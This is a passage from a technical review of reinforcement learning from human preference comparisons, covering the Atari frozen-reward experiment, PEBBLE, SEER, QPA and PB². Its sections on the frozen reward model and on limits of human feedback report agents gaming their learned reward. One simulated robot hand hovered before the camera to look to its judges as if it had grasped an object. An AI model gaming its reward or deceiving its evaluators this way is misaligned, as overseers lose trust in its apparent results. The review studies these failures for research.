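| Seaquest | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Neither learner is better overall. The two systems also differed in how they chose clips and whether they used an ensemble, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the replay buffer. It does show that an off-policy learner can learn from a changing reward, which was in doubt in 2017.

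### Where people did worse than the simulated teacher

Ibarz and colleagues got better results with human labels than with simulated ones only in BeamRider. Results were about the same in most games and clearly worse with human labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

This was partly because people's preferences didn't match the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could benefit from missing the ball on purpose to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a series of dangerous rooms, people marked down clips in which the character died. The game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped it in repetitive behaviour.

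People got 5% to 10% of the labels wrong. When the simulated teacher made errors at this rate, performance barely dropped in most games, but it did drop in Montezuma's Revenge.

In 2017, hints of this kind from people helped in Enduro and with the four-legged robot, but in the 2018 study they mostly hurt performance. Both findings are weak because the 2018 study, like the earlier one, had only one human run to analyse for each game. Human labels also arrived about every 12 rounds, while simulated labels arrived after each round, and this delay could explain some of the gap.

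### The frozen reward model

The 2018 study's most important result came from a small side experiment. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. One would expect this to make learning easier, because the reward model has already been trained on all the labels when the new agent starts.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose throughout training while the true score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that was useless in the game.

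Imprecise timing in the learned reward helps explain how this can happen. The learned reward matched the true one quite well over 1,000 steps, but less well over 25. Suppose the model gives some reward for standing next to a key as well as for picking it up. An ordinary player collects both rewards and moves on, so the error does no harm. But an agent that trains for long enough may discover that it can keep collecting reward by staying next to the key.

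This is a more serious problem than the endless rallies in Pong, where the reward model had been trained only on early behaviour. The frozen models had been trained on labels from an entire successful run, and they still failed with a new agent. An agent's good result is therefore weak evidence that the reward model it trained with is right.

The problem tends to correct itself while labelling continues. When the agent starts to exploit an error, clips of the exploit reach the teacher, who marks them as worse. Ibarz's group saw scores drop temporarily during normal training, especially with noisy labels, but saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reprints the result and also concludes that feedback should continue while the agent is learning.

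Human feedback can correct an exploit only if the teacher can see it. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the people judging it as if it had succeeded. More labels of the same kind would have rewarded the trick. The researchers had to add thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

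The published curves for the frozen-model experiment show one run for each of the three games. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) note in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that the description of the experiment took up only half a page, and they found similar failures with a simulated running robot.

### What was still expensive

Together, the two studies showed that either kind of learner could use comparisons to train neural networks on hard tasks while a teacher saw less than 1% of the agent's experience.

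Labeling was manageable for a laboratory but not trivial. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so the full schedule takes about nine hours of labeling for each game. Runs with human labelers were also slow. Labels came in about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, and at that pace 500 rounds take more than ten days. This may be why there were so few human runs.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost no more than the labels, but this was only because the games ran faster than real time. At the normal speed of 15 steps per second, 50 million steps would take about 39 days of continuous play. Ibarz's agent drew eight old transitions from its buffer for every new step it took, but it still trained for the same 50 million steps as the on-policy agents of 2017. The study showed that old experience remains usable when the reward changes,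 but did not establish whether reusing it could shorten training.

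## How can old experience be reused when the reward keeps changing?

The Atari study of 2018 showed that an agent can learn from old experience under a changing reward, but it did not show that this shortens training. In 2021, Lee and colleagues studied that question with PEBBLE, a method they tested on simulated robots. PEBBLE keeps the agent's old transitions and recomputes their rewards each time the reward model changes.

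### What an out-of-date reward does

Suppose the agent stored a transition with a reward of 0.8, and the reward model, after training on new labels, now predicts 0.1 for it. If γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the next action is 5, the stored reward gives a Bellman target of 0.8 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.75, while the current reward gives 0.1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05.

A difference of 0.7 is small for one transition, but a value adds up the rewards of many steps. If every step had the same error, the values could be off by as much as

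0.7 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.7 / (1 − 0.99) = 70

Reward errors mislead the agent when they affect old transitions but not new ones. An equal error on every step is harmless in a task of fixed length, because it only adds a constant to the return. For example, suppose a robot crawled in the early rounds, when the reward model gave crawling 0.8 per step, and has since started to walk. The current model gives 0.1 per step for crawling and 0.3 for walking, so with a discount factor of 0.99, crawling indefinitely is worth 10 and walking indefinitely is worth 30. If the old rewards are still in the buffer, crawling appears to be worth 80, and the agent goes back to it.

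New experience corrects this mistake slowly. The agent stores its latest crawling steps with a reward of 0.1, but the critic fits the average of everything it draws from the buffer. When old and new crawling steps are equally common, the average reward is 0.45, which is still higher than the reward for walking.

Refitting can also change the scale of the rewards. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their model's predictions every 100,000 steps to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They found that standard deviation by experiment, and training was unstable without a suitable one. If an agent stores its rewards and never updates them, rescaling applies only to new transitions, and the buffer then contains rewards on several scales.

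### Exploring before the first query

An untrained agent produces few clips worth comparing, so PEBBLE begins by training the agent without a teacher. In this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The objective is to maximise the entropy of its visited states, which is higher when they are more widely spread.

Computing this entropy exactly would require knowing how densely the visited states fill each region, which is impractical for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. PEBBLE uses distances instead:

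exploration reward of s = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the *k*-th nearest neighbour of *s* among the states the agent has visited, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. As the agent collects more states near *s*, this distance shrinks and the reward for *s* falls. A distance of 2 gives a reward of 0.69, and a distance of 0.1 gives −2.30. The average of this reward over all visited states rises and falls with the estimated entropy, so an agent that receives high exploration rewards also gathers varied experience.

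Lee and colleagues argue that a teacher can give more informative feedback on varied clips, which leads to a better reward model. But the formula doesn't account for whether a movement is useful, so the robot earns as much for lying on its back in a new position as for standing up, if both are equally unfamiliar.

The exploration phase uses environment steps but no labels. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a variant of PEBBLE that tolerates wrong labels, the agents explore for 20,000 steps.

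### The full algorithm

In plain pseudocode, PEBBLE works like this:

```
start with a random policy, critic and reward model,
an empty replay buffer and an empty set of labels

EXPLORE
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    take an action and store the transition
        with its exploration reward
    update the critic and the actor on a batch from the buffer
keep the policy and the buffer; start a new critic

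LEARN FROM THE TEACHER
repeat until training ends:
    if a feedback session is due and labels remain in the budget:
        pick M pairs of clips from the buffer
        ask the teacher about each pair and add the answers to the labels
        train the reward model on all labels so far
        for every transition in the buffer:
            replace its reward with the new model's prediction
    take an action and store the transition
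        with the current model's prediction
    update the critic and the actor on a batch from the buffer
```

The inner loop over every transition is the relabelling step. Once it finishes, all the rewards in the buffer come from the same model, including those for transitions from the exploration phase. That model also rewards new transitions until the next session, so the critic never trains on a mix of rewards from different models.

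*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists settings for PEBBLE in which training lasts a million steps and the buffer holds a million transitions, so the agent discards almost nothing. Each label compares two 50-step clips. A budget of 1,000 labels therefore covers at most 100,000 steps, a tenth of the agent's experience, and a budget of 100 labels covers at most a hundredth, so the reward model has to supply the rewards for the rest.

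The same settings put feedback sessions 2,000 steps apart. At that spacing, an agent with enough labels for ten sessions would use them up within 20,000 steps and train on a fixed reward for the remaining 98% of the run. Relabelling would then leave the stored rewards unchanged, and the agent would be in the same position as those that exploited a frozen reward model in the Atari study.

### Relabelling everything or only what the agent draws

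PEBBLE recomputes stored rewards each time it refits the reward model, while the 2018 Atari agent computed rewards as it sampled each batch. With the same reward model, the critic receives the same rewards either way, so the choice depends mostly on computation.

Rewriting the buffer takes one prediction per stored transition at each refit, while computing rewards as transitions are drawn takes one prediction per draw. For a PEBBLE agent that trains for a million steps, draws a batch of 256 at each step and has ten feedback sessions, rewriting takes at most ten million predictions and computing rewards at each draw takes 256 million.

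The Atari agent refitted its reward model 500 times and drew only eight transitions per step. Over 50 million steps, computing rewards as transitions were drawn took at least 400 million predictions. Some of the agent's targets summed the rewards of three successive steps, which would raise that figure. Rewriting the rewards in a buffer of a million transitions after every refit would have taken nearly 500 million. So rewriting takes far fewer predictions when refits are rare and the agent reuses its experience heavily, but otherwise the two methods may take similar numbers. If the reward model changed every few steps, rewriting the whole buffer each time would be impractical.

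Lee and colleagues present PEBBLE as the first demonstration that off-policy learning and exploration without reward can substantially improve both sample efficiency and feedback efficiency when an agent learns from a person. That claim is narrower than it may sound, because Ibarz and colleagues had already trained an off-policy agent from comparisons and avoided out-of-date rewards, though they mention it only as a detail of the method. Later papers tend to leave this out. Bai and colleagues, for instance, cite the 2018 study for its use of imitation to speed up learning. PEBBLE added the exploration phase, a learner suited to robot control, and an experiment that measured how much relabelling matters.

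### How much PEBBLE saved

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a simulated teacher on three locomotion tasks (a running cheetah and walking two-legged and four-legged robots) and six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. They repeated the training ten times. The baseline was Preference PPO, the 2017 method rebuilt around proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later on-policy algorithm.

On the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400, 700 or 400 labels, and Preference PPO used 2,100 or 1,400. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE did as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, but Preference PPO did worse than PPO trained on the true reward.

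The fairest comparison is between each method and its own learner trained on the true reward. Soft actor-critic usually needs fewer environment steps than PPO even when both have the true reward, so PEBBLE, which uses soft actor-critic, would have looked faster however well it used the labels. PEBBLE also lost less than Preference PPO when a learned reward replaced the true one, which is better evidence that it uses feedback efficiently. On the robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched soft actor-critic with the true reward, and it beat Preference PPO on all six, even where Preference PPO had more labels.

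Other groups have since run PEBBLE on similar tasks, with less consistent success. Cheng and colleagues tested it with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes and averaged the results over five runs. PEBBLE scored 877 out of 1,000 on the two-legged walking task and pressed a button with the robot arm every time. On the four-legged walking task it averaged 620, with a standard deviation of 194. It hammered in a nail with the arm in 37% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, so some runs must have succeeded on nearly every attempt while others rarely succeeded.

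Lee and colleagues tested relabelling itself only on the four-legged walking task, with 1,400 labels. They started from an agent that neither relabelled its buffer nor explored first. Relabelling improved its performance considerably, and adding the exploration phase made it learn faster and reach a higher final score. The gain from relabelling fits the arithmetic of out-of-date rewards, but one task can't show how large the gain usually is. It should depend on how much the reward model changes between sessions, so a task where the first few labels determine most of the reward should gain less.

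### Old values in the critic

Relabelling corrects the rewards in the buffer, but the critic has already learned from the old ones. Every Bellman target includes the critic's own estimates, so the old rewards continue to influence what it learns.

In the crawling robot example, the critic's old values can persist for many passes over the data. Suppose the critic has learned that crawling is worth 80, and relabelling then cuts its reward to 0.1 per step. The first new target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.3, although the correct value is 10. The error starts at 70, and each full pass over the crawling transitions shrinks it by only 1%. The agent therefore still prefers to crawl for about 125 passes, until the estimate drops below 30, the value of walking. A neural network won't follow this schedule exactly, and soft actor-critic adds further delay because it computes targets from a slowly changing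 copy of the critic. The old values would fade faster with a lower discount factor.

The reward changes most at the end of the exploration phase, when the agent switches from a reward for reaching new states to one learned from the teacher's preferences. Because the critic has so far estimated returns under the novelty reward, PEBBLE discards it and keeps the policy.

Cheng and colleagues found that switching to a new critic can make the policy forget what it learned by exploring. The new critic starts with random estimates and learns from a reward model trained on only a few labels, so it guides the policy poorly. In their tests on two-legged and four-legged walking tasks, with 30% of the labels wrong, performance dropped sharply at the switch.

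Their remedy, which they call a warm start, is to train the reward model during exploration too. Before any labels arrive, it learns to predict the exploration reward, rescaled to fit the model's output range of −1 to 1:

target = (exploration reward − average) / (3 × standard deviation)

The program clips values outside the range. When the exploration phase ends, the policy, the critic and the reward model all reflect the same reward, so the agent can keep all three. The first labels then shift the reward model away from rewarding novelty, and the critic adjusts to the new reward.

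Cheng and colleagues combined the warm start with a filter that drops labels that differ strongly from the reward model's predictions and reverses the most extreme ones. They tested both parts separately, with five runs each. The table shows average scores for walking and average success rates for pressing a button.

| Method | Walking, 10% wrong labels | Walking, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
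|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93 | 22 |
| With warm start | 821 | 483 | 93 | 26 |
| With label filter | 688 | 457 | 97 | 65 |
| With both | 909 | 741 | 100 | 80 |

The warm start on its own added 72 and 52 points on the walking task, but the standard deviations were between 93 and 157, so both gains could be due to chance. It made almost no difference on the button-pressing task. Its effect was much larger when combined with the filter, raising the walking score from 457 to 741 with 30% wrong labels. Cheng and colleagues point out that the filter compares labels with the reward model's predictions, so it needs a sensible model from the start. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better filtering rather than from keeping the critic.

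### A consistent reward can still be wrong

Relabelling gives every transition the newest reward prediction, even if the old one was better. If the new labels all concern walking, the refitted model may score walking more accurately and crawling less accurately. Keeping all the earlier labels, as PEBBLE does, limits this problem. The 2017 Atari system dropped all but its latest labels, which did little harm to its on-policy agent. An off-policy agent with a relabelled buffer would have trained on rewards for states that none of the remaining labels covered.

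Reward models can also be unreliable on unfamiliar behaviour near the current policy, as *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Errors there are especially damaging because they directly affect the next policy update. Relabelling can't help, since the buffer has few transitions from these regions and the teacher has judged even fewer. The paper's method has the agent deliberately explore these regions, then includes some of the unfamiliar clips in its queries to the teacher.

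### Actions the agent has never tried

Off-policy learning can also overestimate the value of untried actions, even with a perfect reward model. The Bellman target uses the value of the action that the current policy would take next. If the agent has never taken that action in that state, the buffer has no record of the result and the critic has to extrapolate. The actor then shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be the ones the critic has overestimated. Later targets spread these errors to earlier states.

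Bai and colleagues argue that learned rewards make this worse. With few labels, the reward model is inaccurate, so the critic learns from wrong rewards and then extrapolates from wrong values. Their algorithm, SEER, adds a second, more cautious estimate of value based only on actions the agent has tried.

Suppose the agent has tried two actions in the next state, with estimated values of 4 and 5, and the critic estimates a value of 9 for a third, untried action. If the policy chooses the third action, the ordinary target for a transition with a reward of 0.1 is 0.1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.01. The cautious target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05.

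For tasks with a limited set of actions, such as puzzle games, SEER organises the replay buffer as a graph. Each state is a point, and each recorded transition is an arrow that carries the action, its predicted reward and the number of times the agent has made it. The cautious estimate Q̂ follows the rule

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ × average over recorded next states s′ of [the highest Q̂(s′, a′) among actions tried in s′]

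where more frequent transitions count for more in the average. SEER still relabels every arrow when the reward model changes.

Bai and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, the cautious estimate converges to a value at or below the true optimal value for the same reward. For the central step, let D be the largest amount by which the cautious estimate exceeds the optimal value anywhere. The reward is the same in both, so any excess must come from the next state, where it is multiplied by γ. The cautious estimate considers only some of the actions there, and their highest value can't exceed the highest among all actions, so the restriction can't add to the excess. Therefore D ≤ γD, and since γ is less than 1, D can't be positive. If the agent has tried every action in every state, the two values are equal.

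The proof uses the environment's true transition probabilities, while the algorithm estimates them from counts. In a stochastic environment, a lucky outcome seen only once could still push the estimate too high. More importantly for preference learning, both values use the learned reward. If the agent has found a way to exploit the reward model, the exploit is in the buffer and the cautious estimate counts the learned reward for it in full.

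Robots have continuous actions, so the agent rarely tries exactly the same one twice. There, SEER trains a second network and replaces the highest value with a soft maximum,

β × log(average of exp(Q / β))

which is close to the ordinary maximum for small β and close to the average for large β. For two equally common values of 4 and 5, it gives 4.62 at β = 1 and 4.52 at β = 6, the setting that Bai and colleagues used.

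SEER keeps the critic and turns the cautious estimate into a cautious policy, which favours tried actions with high values. It then penalises the agent's own policy for departing from the cautious one. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent can still try new actions, but the critic's extrapolated values have less influence on which ones it chooses.

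### How well SEER worked

Bai and colleagues compared SEER with PEBBLE and two of its successors on locomotion, robot-arm, puzzle and construction tasks, using a simulated teacher and five runs per task. Label budgets were small for the field: 100 for the running cheetah, 200 for two-legged walking and 1,000 for four-legged walking. SEER outperformed the others on most tasks. It reached 96% of the best performance on the cheetah task with its 100 labels, and in one construction task it overtook PEBBLE's average performance with 30% of the samples.

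They also tested whether SEER reduces overestimation, as it is meant to. On the cheetah task, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the policy then achieved. The critic clearly overestimated the returns without the penalty, and did so much less with it. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from one task.

SEER's advantage over PEBBLE may come partly from its learner. In the robot tasks, SEER uses TD3, while PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, another off-policy algorithm. Removing the penalty lowered SEER's performance on the cheetah and four-legged tasks, so the penalty helps, but it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the learner.

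SEER also uses label smoothing. Where the teacher prefers the first clip, the reward model trains on (0.95, 0.05) instead of (1, 0). This stops the rewards from growing without limit, because the loss for a single pair is lowest when the summed rewards differ by log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, and a larger gap raises it again. The 10% allowance for random answers in the 2017 system weakens the incentive for larger gaps but never reverses it.

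Bai and colleagues found that some label smoothing helped but too much hurt, especially on harder tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested the same amount of smoothing on PEBBLE with 30% of the labels wrong, and it barely helped. The walking score went from 431 to 425, and the success rate for pressing a button went from 22% to 28%. The two results are compatible because Bai and colleagues tested their method, SEER, with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. Smoothing can keep a model from becoming overconfident about correct labels, but it still trains the model towards the wrong answer when a label is wrong.

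### Resetting networks that learn too little from new data

If the critic still reflects old reward estimates, it can be reset and trained again. This is practical for an off-policy agent because it can train the new critic on the relabelled buffer without taking more environment steps.

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, apply this idea to the reward model as well as the critic. They observe that when queries come only from behaviour close to the current policy, the reward model can overfit to the early labels, which leads to overestimated values. Their method, PoLiCER, uses the critic's outputs to determine when to reset a reward model and its associated Q-function. PoLiCER outperformed earlier methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks, but it also changes how the agent chooses queries, so these results don't isolate the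 effect of the resets.

Reinforcement learning in general has a known problem that the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls primacy bias, in which an agent overfits to its first experiences and then struggles to learn from new ones. Plasticity loss is the wider term for any decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. According to the survey, researchers have moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards measurable properties of the network, such as neurons that no longer respond to any input and weights that have grown very large.

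Learned rewards probably make plasticity loss worse. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) traces plasticity loss in Q-learning to changes in the data as the policy improves and changes in the targets as the value estimates are updated. Each new stage of training also starts from the previous stage's weights instead of a fresh network. In preference-based learning, the reward used to compute the targets changes too, which adds a third source of change for the critic.

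The timing of plasticity loss may add to the difficulty. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the loss is greatest very early in training, and greater still when the agent's observations are noisy. In preference-based learning, early training is also when the reward model has the fewest labels and each new batch can change it the most. The paper also finds that periodic resets help, with plasticity dropping less after each reset until almost no loss occurs between resets. But it distinguishes plasticity loss, which reduces performance gradually, from instability in the value estimates, which can ruin a run.

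These experiments used a replay ratio of four, meaning four updates per environment step, to magnify the effects. The 2018 Atari agent made one update every four steps. Raising the ratio can get more out of stored experience when new experience is hard to collect. With a learned reward, however, it also means more training on the reward model's current mistakes before the teacher can correct them. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, so the best ratio for a known reward may be too high for a learned one.

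## Which pairs of clips should the teacher be asked to compare?

The reward model has to score much behaviour that no teacher has judged, so its accuracy depends on which clips the teacher sees. The simplest approach is to pick pairs at random, and more elaborate rules have often failed to beat it.

### The ideal query

Christiano and colleagues say queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, which is how much better the agent would do, on average, with the teacher's answer than without it.

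Suppose a robot can already walk, which is worth 30, and could switch to a new gait that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 60. Without more labels it should switch, for an average of 35. If the teacher's answer revealed the new gait's value, the robot would use that gait when it was worth 60 and walk otherwise, for an average of 45, so the answer is worth 10. Now suppose that lying on its back is equally likely to be worth −100 or 10. The uncertainty is much larger, but the answer is worth nothing, because walking is better in either case.

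Nobody can compute this value for a real agent. For each candidate pair and each possible answer, the program would have to refit the reward model, train a new policy on it and estimate that policy's performance. A million transitions from 1,000-step episodes contain about 450 billion possible pairs of 50-step clips. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, describes the search for optimal queries as computationally intractable.

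A common substitute is information gain, which measures how far an answer is expected to narrow down the reward. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, write it as

information gain = H(w) − average of H(w | answer)

Here *w* stands for the unknown weights of the reward function, and H is the entropy of the program's belief about them. The average is over the teacher's possible answers, weighted by their probability. An answer that settled the value of the new gait and one that settled the value of lying down would each gain one bit, so information gain can't be used to separate useful questions from useless ones.

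Information gain is also hard to maximise. Tung and colleagues note that the search tends to stop at a pair that is better than similar pairs but not the best overall. Calculating information gain also requires a probability distribution over reward functions. This is manageable for the handful of weights in their tasks, but the reward network in *B-Pref* has more than 130,000 weights.

### Rules a program can compute

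*B-Pref* compares several rules that avoid these calculations. Uniform sampling picks pairs from the buffer at random. The other rules start with a random batch of candidate pairs and keep some of them.

The entropy rule keeps the pairs whose outcome the reward model finds hardest to predict. If P is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip, the entropy is

−P·log₂ P − (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P)

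If the reward model predicts with probability P that the teacher will prefer the first clip, the entropy of that prediction is 1 bit at P = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at P = 0.9. The disagreement rule needs an ensemble of reward models and keeps the pairs for which their predictions have the highest variance.

Suppose three reward models predict the probability that the teacher will prefer the first clip in a pair. They predict 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for one pair, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another. The average is 0.5 both times, so the entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit for each pair, but the variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.107 for the second. The models agree on the first pair, so no answer would favour one over another, whereas a label for the second pair can help settle which model is right. If the three were equally credible beforehand and the teacher prefers the first clip in the second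 pair, the credibility of the model that predicted 0.9 rises from 33% to 60%, and that of the model that predicted 0.1 falls to 7%.

Information gain also distinguishes the two pairs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) estimates it from a sample of possible reward functions, with a formula equivalent to the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits for the second.

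The models in an ensemble can agree without being right, though. If none of three models was trained on anything like a given pair of clips, all three may predict 0.5, and the disagreement rule would then skip a pair worth asking the teacher about.

Coverage sampling does not use the reward model and tries to choose pairs that differ from one another. It treats each pair as a point whose coordinates are the states of both clips, and picks points so that no candidate is far from its nearest pick. Hybrid sampling shortlists pairs by entropy or disagreement and then applies coverage sampling to the shortlist, which avoids asking the teacher nearly the same question repeatedly in one session.

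### How the rules compare

*B-Pref* tested these rules with PEBBLE on four-legged walking, with ten runs per rule. Entropy and disagreement did best. Coverage did not improve on uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

The benchmark includes a simulated teacher that marks close pairs as equal. It marked more ties when pairs were chosen by the two uncertainty-based rules, entropy and disagreement, than by the other rules, yet those two rules still led to higher returns. A tie is informative when the teacher reports it honestly, but a person who has to choose between two nearly equal clips may pick one more or less at random.

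*B-Pref* also varied the number of queries per session while keeping the total number of labels fixed. A decreasing schedule began with sessions twice as large as those of a constant schedule, and an increasing schedule began with sessions half as large. Neither helped much in most environments. Timing can matter, since the 2017 Pong agent failed when it received all its labels at the start, but changing the initial session size by a factor of two apparently makes little difference.

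Choosing pairs by how much the reward models disagree helped on four-legged walking, but that result is hard to generalise. The rule hurt performance on some tasks in the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, who called their version a crude approximation, and Ibarz and colleagues found no gain from it on Atari.

### Queries about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a query can improve the reward model overall without helping the agent, because it concerns states that the current policy no longer visits. They give the example of a robot that is struggling to pick up blocks while its teacher answers questions about not hurting people. The answers are correct and informative, but they don't help the robot learn to grasp a block.

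They demonstrate the problem with an agent that has to cross a flat square from one corner to another, moving at most one unit in each direction per step. The simulated teacher compares five-step clips by how close the agent stays to the goal, and gives only eight labels. Uniform sampling and disagreement usually picked clips from outside the region the current policy was visiting. When PEBBLE picked recent clips, the agent learned faster. The learned reward differed from the true one, but it penalised detours more sharply.

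Hu and colleagues also measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried clips, on the two-legged walking, two-legged running and running cheetah tasks. The probability was low for PEBBLE's usual queries and much higher for recent clips. Querying recent clips also led to better performance. The measure only covers which actions the policy would choose in the clips' states, so it can be high even if the policy would never reach those states.

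Their method, QPA, makes three main changes to PEBBLE.

It picks queries at random from the agent's most recent episodes, usually the last ten, whereas their version of PEBBLE used the last hundred. In the walking task, ten episodes are 10,000 steps and feedback sessions were 20,000 steps apart, so every clip came from behaviour since the previous session.

QPA also changes which transitions the critic learns from. It uses hybrid experience replay, which draws half of each batch from the whole replay buffer and half from recent episodes. With 10,000 recent transitions in a buffer of 500,000, the critic draws each recent transition about 51 times as often as an old one. Once the labels run out, QPA goes back to drawing uniformly from the whole buffer.

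Finally, it uses a single reward model, since it no longer needs an ensemble to measure disagreement.

Hu and colleagues support the design with a bound on the critic's error. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the states and actions the current policy visits, and let α be the critic's average error there in estimating returns under the learned reward. Then the critic's average error relative to the true reward satisfies

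error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

The first term arises because reward errors add up over later steps, as they do with out-of-date rewards. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 times ε. The argument assumes that the states one step later are distributed like the current ones, which is true only of a policy's long-run behaviour. Recent queries reduce ε, and hybrid replay reduces α. But the bound only covers the agent's current behaviour, so an agent with perfectly accurate values for that behaviour may still fail to identify a better one.

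### How well QPA worked

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF on nine tasks. SURF is a variant of PEBBLE that also trains on labels predicted by its own reward model. A simulated teacher gave all three methods the same number of labels. The table shows average scores over five runs for locomotion and success rates in percent for the robot arm.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
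|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Running cheetah | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 100 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58 | 47 | 65 | 92 |
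| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

QPA outperformed both competing methods on every task, and that consistency is better evidence than any single result. On the drawer task, for example, it beat PEBBLE by 7 percentage points, but the standard deviations were above 40. The gains on the two-legged walking and cheetah tasks are more convincing.

Some of QPA's gain comes from changes other than its choice of queries. QPA also cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs and trains the reward model on those. When Hu and colleagues added the parts to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries improved the final results and the shorter pairs usually helped. The method also needed hybrid replay to succeed, though raising the recent share of each replay batch from 50% to 80% made little difference.

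Picking clips from the last 50 episodes removed the advantage on four-legged running. Picking from only the last five was not always better than picking from the last ten, perhaps because the clips were too alike to be worth comparing.

In a small trial on the cheetah task, two members of the research team gave 100 labels, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. They also judged the cheetah's movement differently from the simulated teacher, which preferred a cheetah lying down but still sliding forward to one standing still. The agent trained on the human labels moved more naturally.

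Other researchers have had less success with QPA. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on six robot-arm tasks with five runs each, and its average success rate was 53%, the same as PEBBLE's. QPA did better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and worse at closing a window (26% against 60%).

Misalignment also can't explain all the earlier failures of the disagreement rule. Hu and colleagues point out that the queries of on-policy learners, such as the 2017 system, are naturally about current behaviour. The 2018 Atari agent was off-policy, but it took its clips from the latest round of training, much as QPA does. Poor uncertainty estimates are a more likely cause in both cases.

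### Can local queries trap the agent?

If the teacher only sees clips of the agent's current behaviour, the reward model may never learn that quite different behaviour would be better. Hu and colleagues tested this concern by taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer, and performance on locomotion tasks declined. They argue that an old clip shows high-reward behaviour only by chance, so the labels are better used to improve the current policy.

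This is a weak test of the objection because the buffer holds the agent's behaviour from earlier in training, most of it worse than what the agent does now. The experiment shows that clips of past behaviour are a poor use of labels, but leaves open whether clips of new and different behaviour would be too.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, tested new behaviour by training three agents at once on a shared reward model. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for being distinguishable:

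reward = r̂(s, a) + λ·log q(i | s)

Here q(*i* | *s*) is the probability, estimated by a separate network from the state alone, that the state came from agent *i*. An agent gets a larger bonus for visiting states the others don't, because those states are easier to attribute to it. It receives the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, which stops it from being different at the expense of the task. After each feedback session, the program copies the anchor's networks to the other two agents and switches the bonus off for about 5,000 steps, so that all three can adapt to the new reward before the bonus resumes. The teacher compares clips across the three agents.

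In one maze, QPA and PB² began with the same four labels, and both learned a reward that wrongly favoured the upper left. QPA was still in that area after 20 labels. By the twelfth label, one of PB²'s three agents had found the right route. The teacher could then compare that route with what the other agents were doing, and the updated reward led the other agents to it too.

The average scores are less clear-cut. The table covers the maze and an open square like the one in the QPA paper. Each score is an average of five runs, and higher is better.

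| Task | Labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| Open square | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| Open square | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| Open square | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 |

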